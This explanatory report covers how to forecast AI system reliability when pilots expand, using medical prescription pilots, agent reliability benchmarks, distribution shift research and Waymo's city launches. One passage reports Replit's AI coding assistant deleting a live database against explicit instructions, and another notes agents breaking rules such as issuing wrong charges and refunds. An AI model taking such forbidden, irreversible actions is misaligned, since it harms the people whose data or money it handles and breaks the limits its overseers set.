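Medical pilots are much smaller. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The pilot has three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the first, which covers the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, which runs up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

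An error-free run of 100 patients would give an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, and a run of 500 would lower it to 0.6%. The pilot requires an error-free run only for serious adverse events. For everything else, the AI needs 95% agreement with the physicians and written approval from the state. If physicians disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%.

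The first stage is also weaker evidence about serious harm than the 3% implies, because two physicians can stop a dangerous prescription. If the 500 patients include the first 100, only 400 will have received prescriptions that nobody checked beforehand. If none of those 400 were seriously harmed, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 0.75%.

Whether a 0.75% bound on serious harm is good enough depends on the drug. It may be tolerable for acne treatment, which Nolla describes as "low risk", at the start of a closely watched programme, but it would be much too loose for a blood thinner. The monthly sample adds less protection than it might seem to. If the AI treated 1,000 patients in a month and made five mistakes that caused no obvious side effects, the 10% sample would have a 59% chance of including none of them.

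State authorisation does not change these numbers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and explicitly does not endorse the technology. A provision more useful to forecasters lets the company share data for "statistical validation" with outside auditors the office has vetted.

In a second Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months the AI's decisions generally matched the physicians' judgment, though the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s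 AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out.

If Doctronic's pilot handled 1,250 patients without an error, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.24%, which is lower than Nolla's. But the pilot covers 192 drugs, an average of fewer than seven patients per drug. If the AI got the dosing of one uncommon drug wrong, it could repeat the mistake with every patient who took it, and the pilot might include one such patient or none.

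### Repeated trips on a few routes

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and a pilot's trials seldom are. A car that repeats a route goes through the same junctions and awkward turns every time. If it handles them on the first ten trips, it will probably handle them on the eleventh, so the eleventh trip adds little information about how it would perform on other streets.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which they meet when they interview several people in the same household:

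effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of trips and m is the number of trips on each route. The correlation within a route, ρ (rho), measures how much more alike the outcomes of two trips are on the same route than on different routes. If ρ is 0, every trip is an independent trial. If ρ is 1, all trips on a route end the same way, and the pilot has only as many independent trials as it has routes.

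If a pilot has 1,000 trips on 10 routes, m is 100. With ρ at 0.1, the effective sample is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 92. Using the effective sample in the rule of three is an approximation, but it gives a fair idea of how much precision is lost. In the table, ρ stays at 0.1 and no trip fails.

| Routes | Trips per route | Total trips | Effective sample | 95% upper bound on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
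| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

In the second row the company makes 99,000 more trips than in the first, but learns only about as much from them as it would from eight trips on new routes. When ρ is 0.1, trips on ten routes can never provide more information than 100 independent trips, however many the company makes. It could have learned far more by spreading its first 1,000 trips over 100 routes.

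This discount applies to claims about routes outside the pilot. If the company only wants to run more trips on the same ten routes, all 1,000 trips count as evidence about those routes, as long as conditions there stay the same.

Choosing ρ is the hard part, because a pilot with no failures contains no information about whether failures cluster by route. A forecaster can estimate ρ from more common events, such as hard braking or requests for remote help, or try several values and see whether the conclusion changes. Failures can also cluster by weather, time of day and software version. A new version can remove old faults and introduce new ones, so miles driven with the previous version should not count in full.

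The invoice agent's 2,000 invoices came from 40 suppliers, about 50 from each, and each supplier used the same layout for all its invoices. With ρ at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 339 independent invoices. The agent's unaided failure rate was 5%. Treating all 2,000 invoices as independent gives a 95% range of 4% to 6%, while using the effective sample size of 339 gives about 3% to 7%. Even the wider range applies only to suppliers similar to these 40.

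### Tasks with many steps

A pilot may test short tasks when the real job consists of long ones. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.99^50, or about 61%. To finish 99% of such tasks, the agent could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. Many mistakes are easy to repair. A program that will not run produces an error message, and the agent can read it and try again. If the agent makes errors at rate e and repairs a share r of them, its chance of completing s steps is

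(1 − e(1 − r))ˢ

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps finishes 61% of 50-step tasks if it repairs none of its errors, 78% if it repairs half and 95% if it repairs nine in ten. An agent that is good at noticing its mistakes can therefore complete far longer tasks than one that has the same error rate but rarely notices them.

An agent cannot undo an error when the harm is immediate. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Paying a fraudster is a similar mistake. For steps where such errors are possible, the simple multiplication is still the right calculation, so a log of the pilot should separate errors the agent could undo from those it could not.

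The multiplication also assumes that every task has the same error rate. If the agent never errs on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average is still 99% per step, but it completes 68% of 50-step tasks rather than the predicted 61%. The prediction can also be too high, because one mistake can make the next more likely. An agent that writes a wrong account number in its notes may rely on it for the rest of the day. In 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after the chatbot behaved strangely in long ones.

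Nobody has a general law for how errors build up. Rabanser and colleagues list this as an open question, including whether the growth rate depends on task length or agent design. Measuring success on some full-length tasks is therefore safer than calculating it from success on single steps.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

An agent can also give different results when it attempts exactly the same task twice. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, has a stricter counterpart called pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

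pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

The figure for a set of tasks is the average across them. Pass^k suits work in which many customers make the same request and each expects the right answer. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that, given the same customer details and policy, approves a refund on three attempts and refuses it on two.

An average success rate does not determine pass^k. The three agents below all succeed on 80% of attempts.

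| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | over 99.9% | 17% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 60% of the time on the others | over 99.9% | 51% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of the tasks, and never on the others | 80% | 80% |

The third agent has the lowest pass@8 but would be the easiest to deploy. A company could find out which tasks it fails on and give those to a person. The first agent might fail on any task, so a person would have to check all of its work.

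Telling these agents apart requires repeated runs of each task. Raising the overall average success rate to the eighth power gives 17% for all three agents, which is right only for the first. The usual estimate of pass^k for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

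### Fifteen models tested for reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made repeated runs of this kind on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The study therefore does not cover models released this autumn. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent plays an airline's customer service worker who can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24.

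Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task's instructions, gave its tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the names and formats of the data it received. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. A separate language model judged whether the agent had broken rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity.

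From these runs they calculated twelve measures under four headings.

| Heading | What the measures cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and the same cost | Outcomes were inconsistent in all models; the order of actions varied more than the mix; costs varied widely |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool faults, format changes and reworded instructions | Near the maximum for faults and formats; uneven for rewording |
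| Predictability (3) | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than failures, and a score combining the two | Confidence matched success better in recent models; separating successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

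Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were generally more reliable, but their accuracy had also improved more than their reliability.

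In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when a tool timed out or a date changed format, yet some, oddly, did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. The newest models were generally a little better at this. The first result is encouraging for the invoice agent, since a new accounting program may well use different field names and date formats. However, the researchers warn that they tried only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

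The overall score's slow rise partly reflects what the score counts. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left out safety, where recent models did much better, so that a good average could not hide a rare disaster. Tolerance of tool faults and tolerance of format changes together make up two-ninths of the score, and most models already had little room to improve on them. Another ninth rewards an agent for taking the same actions in the same order each time, which matters to an auditor but not to a customer who only wants a refund.

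The low consistency of outcomes is more troubling, though the measure is strict. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures. A single failure in five runs lowers the score from 1 to 0.36, and two failures lower it to 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do. They also tested each agent with only one scaffold, the software that supports the model, and a better one might have changed the results. The model that judged safety may have made mistakes, and the choice and weighting of the measures were partly subjective. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its answers, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

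They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety for agents before moving them from pilot to production, with higher minimums for agents that work unsupervised. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable without supervision.

### Whether capable models still need separate tests

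Evaluators need to measure reliability separately from accuracy because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A model may also do well on a benchmark's own wording and much worse when somebody rephrases it. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, which would always be right and therefore consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep making the tasks harder.

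pass^k can be used to calculate how close to perfect an agent has to be. For a given average success rate, pass^8 is lowest when the agent is equally unreliable on every task and highest when it always fails on some tasks and always succeeds on the rest.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 95% | 66% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
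| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

You can judge consistency almost entirely from the average when it is 99.9%, but very little when it is 80%. The objection is therefore stronger for a company with one fixed job than for researchers who move on to harder benchmarks. The invoices from the agent's forty suppliers will not get harder every year, and a better model could plausibly reach 99.9% on them. If the company then gives the agent the German subsidiary's invoices and the average falls to 80%, it will need repeated runs again to know which invoices it can trust the agent to handle.

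## Finding what will change in the new setting

A pilot's failure rate applies only to the pilot's conditions. To use it elsewhere, a forecaster has to work out what will be different and how much each difference matters. The success rate tends to fall for one of five reasons. The new setting may have more hard cases, or kinds of event that didn't occur in the pilot. The system may have relied on cues that don't work there, or on maps and rules that engineers prepared for the old setting. Or the company may run so many units that one problem affects them all. A forecaster can check for most of these before the expansion begins.

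### More hard cases

The sum used earlier for dry and rainy trips, in which each failure rate counts in proportion to its share of trips, works for easy and hard cases too. Take a car that fails on 0.1% of easy trips and 5% of hard ones. If 95% of trips in the pilot city are easy, its failure rate there is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%

In a city where only 70% of trips are easy, it is

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 5% = 1.57%

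Failures are four and a half times as common. If only the mix of trips has changed, the failure rate within each category stays the same. If the car also fails more often on easy trips, something else has gone wrong.

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored each picture by how much it confused a set of image-recognition models. New datasets contained more of the confusing pictures, and this was a major source of the fall in accuracy. Because the score comes from the models' outputs, a picture that counts as hard may look ordinary to a person. A forecaster who sorts trips by what people find difficult could therefore miss the kinds of trips that confuse the system.

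To check whether the mix of cases will change, the forecaster sorts the pilot's log into categories, estimates each category's share in the new setting and recalculates the overall failure rate. The shares are fairly easy to estimate from traffic counts, weather records or a year of the German subsidiary's old invoices. Failure rates on hard cases are less certain, because a pilot contains so few of them. Suppose that 50 of a pilot's 1,000 trips were hard and two of those failed. The observed failure rate on hard trips is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. In a city where 30% of trips are hard, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.2%. A few hundred more hard trips would narrow this range far more than thousands of easy ones.

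The categories also have to be fine enough. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, including snow-covered roads, icy roads and snow piled along the edges. A single failure rate for "snow" from a city that ploughs its streets well would be misleading in a city that leaves ice on them. At the time, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow. By the rule of three, even 30,000 miles without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below one in 10,000 miles, and the evidence for any one type of snow would be weaker. Waymo also tests on closed courses and in simulation, and says it will set rules for when its cars operate according to local conditions. Such rules are another way to deal with a harder mix, since keeping cars off the road during whiteouts removes those trips from the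 sum.

### Kinds of event the pilot never met

An event that never happened in the pilot has no failure rate to put into the sum. A forecaster can still estimate how often such events will turn up. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new kind is

P(new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the number of events in the log and n₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. If a log of 10,000 events includes 120 kinds that occurred once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 1.2%.

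Of the 10,000 events in the log, 120 have no match among the other 9,999, so 1.2% were new compared with all the rest. The next event will be compared with 10,000 events instead of 9,999, so its chance of being new should be about the same. A kind with probability p occurs exactly once in N events with probability Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The probability that it has not occurred in those N events but comes next is p(1 − p)ᴺ. Dividing the first expression by N gives almost exactly the second when p is small, and adding up over all kinds gives the estimate.

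The 1.2% includes new kinds of event that the system can handle, so it is not a failure rate. If the system handles three-quarters of them, the rest add 0.3 percentage points to its failure rate. The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort events. A log might contain 200 cases of "animal in the road" but only one each of "horse" and "turkey". A reasonable rule is to separate two events when they call for different responses.

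The estimate holds only for the pilot's own conditions, because it assumes that the next event comes from the same source as the ones in the log. A car in a desert suburb could record a million events and produce a very low estimate without ever encountering a snowplough. The invoice agent might find almost nothing new among its forty suppliers, then find unfamiliar tax lines on nearly every invoice from the German subsidiary. Repeated events also make the estimate too low. A street festival that causes 300 road closures in an afternoon makes the log longer without adding much variety.

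It is better to collect a sample in the new setting itself. People can drive the streets before the service opens, or the agent can process copies of the subsidiary's invoices without paying them. The forecaster then counts the events of kinds that don't appear in the pilot's log. If 60 of the first 1,000 events are new in this way, the rate is 6%, five times the Good–Turing figure from the pilot.

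A system will not necessarily fail on something new. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and uses it to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are still clear. The car's other software might detect room to pass, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. This is one of the better reasons to think that general models make rare situations easier to handle, though Waymo gives no success rate. Waymo also says that such models, used alone, react too slowly to control a car from moment to moment and are not good enough at judging where things are. They should therefore help more with a fire visible from a distance than with a mattress that falls off the truck in front.

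### Shortcuts

A system can also fail on an event that looks familiar to a person. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. The paper describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The program had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token on the image. It then guessed fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate, without learning much about pneumonia.

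Ordinary testing cannot reveal this. Engineers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, so the tokens appear in both and the shortcut works in both. A pilot on the same streets as the training data has the same weakness. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts, because even very large ones contain systematic biases. The invoice agent might have learned that the amount to pay is the largest number on the page. That rule could work for all forty suppliers but fail for a firm that prints the customer's credit limit on its invoices.

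Shortcuts are easy to find in driving models. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven models in a simulator on 100 pairs of short routes. Each pair had the same location and traffic, but one route contained something the models had not trained on, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Success rates were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the unfamiliar routes. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from one roadworks scene but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, even though the simulator gave the model the exact position of every object. It had apparently learned to go around cones rather than obstacles in general.

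The four strongest models did worst in scenes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. Their scores fell by 54% on average in those scenes, but by only 7% when they had to slow down for something that looked unusual, so some of what they had learned carried over. A program with hand-written rules lost less than 2% across all the routes, which shows that a car could complete them. But the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenes, so its score doesn't show how well a system handles scenes it wasn't prepared for. The models were also research models tested in a simulator, and driverless-car companies train their software on far more varied data.

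A driving model can even score well on some tests without seeing the traffic around it. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a driving model's cameras with stored impressions of earlier drives at the same place. The model still scored 91.1 on a widely used test called NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras. The main version of the test covers only four seconds of driving and gives the model the car's current speed and acceleration, so if the human driver had already begun to brake, the model only had to keep braking. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) calls this habit "drive by inertia". On Bench2Drive, a simulator test with longer routes that start from a standstill, the model completed 9.5% of routes successfully without cameras, against 30.5% with them. A forecaster should therefore ask how long each test lasted and whether other road users could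 react to the car.

A system can give a sensible explanation without having used the right cue. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained small vision-language models to explain accidents on video before choosing whether to stop, slow down or keep going. They then hid parts of the scene. People changed their decisions only when the cause of the accident was hidden, but the models changed theirs about as often when an irrelevant part was hidden as when the cause was. Larger models may do better, but the test would be equally useful for them.

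### Models that tie in the pilot and differ elsewhere

Two systems with the same pilot score may have learned different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. All scored very close to 75.9% on the standard test, with a typical spread of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged about 20%, with a spread of 2.4 points. The small differences on the standard test did not predict which models would do better on the pixelated pictures.

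The same happened with ten models that look for diabetic eye disease. Their results were similar on the camera types used in training and varied more on a new type. Models that had first trained on 300 million other pictures were more accurate throughout, but their results also varied far more on some altered pictures than on the standard test.

This matters when a company updates its software between the pilot and the expansion, as nearly all do. The new version may perform as well as the old one in the pilot city but transfer less well. Evidence about transfer therefore applies only to the version tested, so a company has to repeat at least some of its tests after retraining. It can also train several versions and keep the one that does best under changed conditions.

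D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that can expose both problems. The first divides existing results into groups, such as night trips or handwritten invoices, and compares them. The second runs the system on data that differ in a known way, such as images from a new camera. The third changes one detail and checks whether the output changes when it should. Removing the traffic cones was a test of the third kind, and Rabanser and colleagues ran another when they reworded the instructions they gave to AI agents. For the invoice agent, an engineer could add a large credit limit to fifty old invoices and see whether the agent tries to pay it.

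### Whether better systems transfer better

Pilot performance does have some bearing on performance elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on both familiar and unfamiliar data, including satellite photographs from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. In most comparisons, the models that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data, and the relationship was often very close. For the satellite photographs, accuracy on familiar data explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar data. The models were still less accurate on the unfamiliar data, so the relationship indicates which system is likely to do better, but doesn't mean that system will keep its old success rate.

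The results form a straight line only on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, which has an awkward consequence for very reliable systems. Suppose a system that succeeds 90% of the time in its original setting succeeds 80% of the time in a new one, and other systems lose the same distance on the stretched scale.

| Success at home | Success in the new setting | Growth in failures |
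|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2 times |
| 99% | 97.0% | 3 times |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 4 times |

The more reliable system loses fewer percentage points, but its failure rate rises by a larger factor. The last row is only an illustration, because image-recognition tests are weak evidence about systems that must work almost every time.

The driving models in the simulator mostly followed the same pattern. The scores below combine success rate with driving quality.

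| Model | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| Orion | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| UniAD | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| TCP | 30.3 | 27.5 |

A buyer could safely have rejected the bottom three systems from their scores on the familiar routes. But a lead of 14 points among the top four shrank to 6 points on the changed routes, and TransFuser++ overtook PlanT 2.0. The correlation is much more useful for separating weak systems from strong ones than for choosing between strong ones.

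Sometimes a model's accuracy in familiar settings doesn't predict its accuracy in a new one. Miller and colleagues found this with slides of breast tissue, which hospitals stain and photograph differently. Among models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, but Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, deliberately reversed this relationship. They trained models on satellite photographs in which the region was a misleading clue to the content, and added errors to the training labels at a rate of 50%. Among models that had memorised the wrong labels, those that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. The usual relationship held when training stopped before the models had memorised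 everything. In a simpler experiment with some wrong labels, more data made the problem worse. Few companies have records with a 50% error rate, but one that trains an agent on clerks' past decisions should check how often the clerks were right.

Researchers also dispute whether the usual tests are fair. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the close relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data is an artefact of test data in which shortcuts still work, so a model that uses them appears to transfer well. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, broke down the average results and found groups of cases, sometimes more than half of the new data, in which models with higher accuracy on the original data had lower accuracy.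 For example, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity.

An algorithm that searches for groups where the relationship reverses is bound to find some. Salaudeen and colleagues partly address this problem, because their groups had recognisable content and they separated out cases that were just hard to classify. Their result means that a new hospital should look at results for each group of patients before it trusts the average, not that the better model is usually the worse choice there.

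### Maps, rules and other local preparation

The maps, traffic rules and supplier instructions that engineers prepare for a system's first setting do not carry over to the next. This problem is recognisable because the system does badly on arrival and improves sharply once somebody repeats the preparation. Since repeating it recovers most of the lost performance, the forecaster needs to know how much that will cost.

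The simplest check is to remove the preparation done for the pilot site and run the system there again. The invoice agent succeeds on 95% of invoices in the pilot and 80% at the German subsidiary. If engineers delete every supplier-specific rule and the agent's success rate in the pilot drops to 88%, then about 7 of the 15 percentage points lost in Germany would come from missing rules, which somebody could write for the new suppliers, and the other 8 would have a different cause.

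A model trained in only one city is also fitted to that city. Research results often don't show this effect. *CityGen* (2026) points out that models are normally trained and tested on nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, using the same two cities, Boston and Singapore. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trained a model on Boston alone and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The average error in its planned path rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Adjusting the model while it was in use recovered between a tenth and a third of the lost accuracy in two districts and slightly more than a third in the other.

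When Löwens and colleagues removed all the Pittsburgh data from their camera-based model's training and tested it only in Pittsburgh, its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. This result most likely differs so much from the Boston model's because the camera-based model had still trained on several other cities, whereas the Boston model had trained on only one and then had to drive on the left. Forecasters should therefore ask how many different places a system has trained on, as well as how many miles it has driven.

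Adapting a driving model to a new city may also be getting easier. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted models from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh without examples of local people driving, using the same settings for both cities. The adapted models did substantially better than the originals.

Detailed maps are the most disputed form of local preparation. Waymo calls them a "prior", meaning information the car has before its sensors detect the road. It says maps speed up its validation, so it can offer a driverless service from the first trip. They also help in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and they leave more of the car's computing power for what is new, such as a detour. Waymo says its cars use the map as an input alongside the sensors, and that its mapping software updates the map continuously.

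Tesla and the British company Wayve have built their systems largely on the view that cars should drive without detailed maps. These maps are expensive because somebody has to map every street before a service opens and then keep the map current. Roadworks can make it wrong overnight, and a car that depends on it may then drive worse than one that never had it. People also manage in unfamiliar cities with only simple directions.

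Löwens and colleagues provide some evidence for each side. A model given only its own motion scored 72.9 on NAVSIM. Adding a detailed map, but no cameras, raised the score to 86.6, while adding cameras, but no such map, raised it to 93.7. The map gave about two-thirds of the improvement that cameras did, so it contains much of the information a car needs for the next few seconds of driving. But the camera model's results in Pittsburgh suggest that it could infer the layout of streets it had never seen. These results don't show how much a map reduces rare failures over a million miles, where Waymo's argument is strongest.

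The approaches with and without maps have also become more similar. Waymo says the AI model behind its driving software can now produce detailed maps itself, which should make each new city cheaper to prepare. That leaves open how the car drives when the map is wrong or missing, and Waymo's posts give no figures for that. A forecaster should ask companies that use maps for their failure rate on streets that had recently changed, and companies that don't for their failure rate in fog and at complicated junctions, where a map would have helped most.

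### Problems that appear only with many units

A month without failures in one car doesn't show that a fleet of the same cars will be reliable. Failure rates are usually calculated as if each unit fails independently, but units share software, a phone network, a pool of human helpers and the same streets. One event can stop many of them together, as the power cut in San Francisco did to Waymo's cars in December 2025.

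This risk barely shows up in averages. If each of 1,000 cars is stuck 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, then on average one car is stuck, and the chance that ten or more are stuck at any given moment is about one in 9 million. If a power cut also stops the whole fleet for an hour once a year, the average time stuck rises only from 0.1% to about 0.11%, but for that hour all 1,000 cars are stationary in the road.

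Human helpers can run out in the same way. If each of the 1,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight helpers are busy at any time, and a team of 20 normally has people to spare. But if every car reaches a dark traffic light and asks at once, the team can answer only 40 requests a minute, and the last car waits 25 minutes. A pilot with 20 cars and five helpers would clear the same event in two minutes. Pilots tend to have plenty of staff per unit, and companies expect to reduce that ratio as they grow, so a pilot's short queues are poor evidence about the larger service.

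Software agents share weaknesses too. If a thousand companies use the same invoice agent, a forged invoice that gets past it at one company may get past it at the others, which gives criminals good reason to try. An outage at the underlying model's supplier stops every agent, possibly on the last day of the month, when most payments are due. A faulty update can introduce the same mistake into all of them overnight.

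A large fleet also has advantages, because an update can correct a fault in every unit at once and the fleet meets rare events sooner. Waymo's cars act as mobile weather stations and share what they learn about road conditions with the rest of the fleet in the city, so if one finds an icy bridge, the others can use that information.

A small pilot will seldom reveal these problems, so the forecaster has to look for them. The forecaster can start by listing everything that all the units depend on and estimating what would happen if each item failed for an hour. The company can also run a drill, sending its helpers an hour of simulated requests at the volume a full fleet would produce, with the staffing it plans to have for that fleet. An equivalent test for an agent is to run a month's invoices through it in a day and see how many exceptions the remaining clerks can handle.

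## Learning from the expansion of driverless services

Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 and in San Francisco in June 2024. In 2026 it took its first public riders in ten more metropolitan areas, four of them on a single day. Cruise also expanded quickly, then closed. Tesla began much later, with a different kind of system. Their records are the best available evidence of what happens when a driverless pilot moves to new cities, although each company chose which cities to enter and which figures to publish.

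### Waymo's cities from 2016 to 2026

Waymo usually opens a city in four steps. Specialists test the cars from the driver's seat, then employees ride with nobody at the wheel. Next, invited members of the public ride, and finally anyone can hail a car.

| Area | Testing for the service began | First driverless operation | First public riders | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2016 | October 2017 | 2017, with an operator aboard | October 2020 |
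| San Francisco | 2021 | March 2022 | August 2021, with an operator aboard | June 2024 |
| Miami | 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| Orlando | 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | 24 February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Dallas | 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Houston | 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | 24 February 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
| San Antonio | 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
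| San Diego | 2025 | Summer 2026 | September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Tampa | 2025 | Summer 2026 | September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Denver | Autumn 2025 | Summer 2026 | September 2026 | Still by invitation |
| Las Vegas | 2025 | Summer 2026 | September 2026 | Still by invitation |

Los Angeles opened to everyone in November 2024, Austin and Atlanta in March and June 2025, and Nashville in June 2026.

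Waymo took three years in Phoenix to get from its first driverless operation to a service open to everyone, and 27 months in San Francisco. It took about eight months in Dallas and about three months in both San Diego and Tampa. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* says that removing the human specialist was once a technical feat but has "become routine". Dolgov said on Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, that Waymo needed about eight years to get from its first driverless operation to its first outside riders in four cities, and then added four cities in a day.

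That day was 24 February 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026), and the launches brought the total to ten metropolitan areas. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 at the start of September. Las Vegas became the 15th later that month.

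New services start small, however. The first riders in each city came from a waiting list, and new service areas usually cover only 20 to 60 square miles. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the Dallas service had served nearly 150,000 people from its list before it opened to everyone. Its service area is still about 47 square miles, compared with 353 in Phoenix, so a forecaster who only counts cities would miss a large difference in scale.

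Area is a better measure of growth, and it has also risen quickly. Waymo served about 218 square miles in February 2024 and about 1,890 in October 2026. It added nearly 250 of those square miles in roughly a week at the end of October, across five cities where it already operated (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That addition was larger than its entire service area in February 2024.

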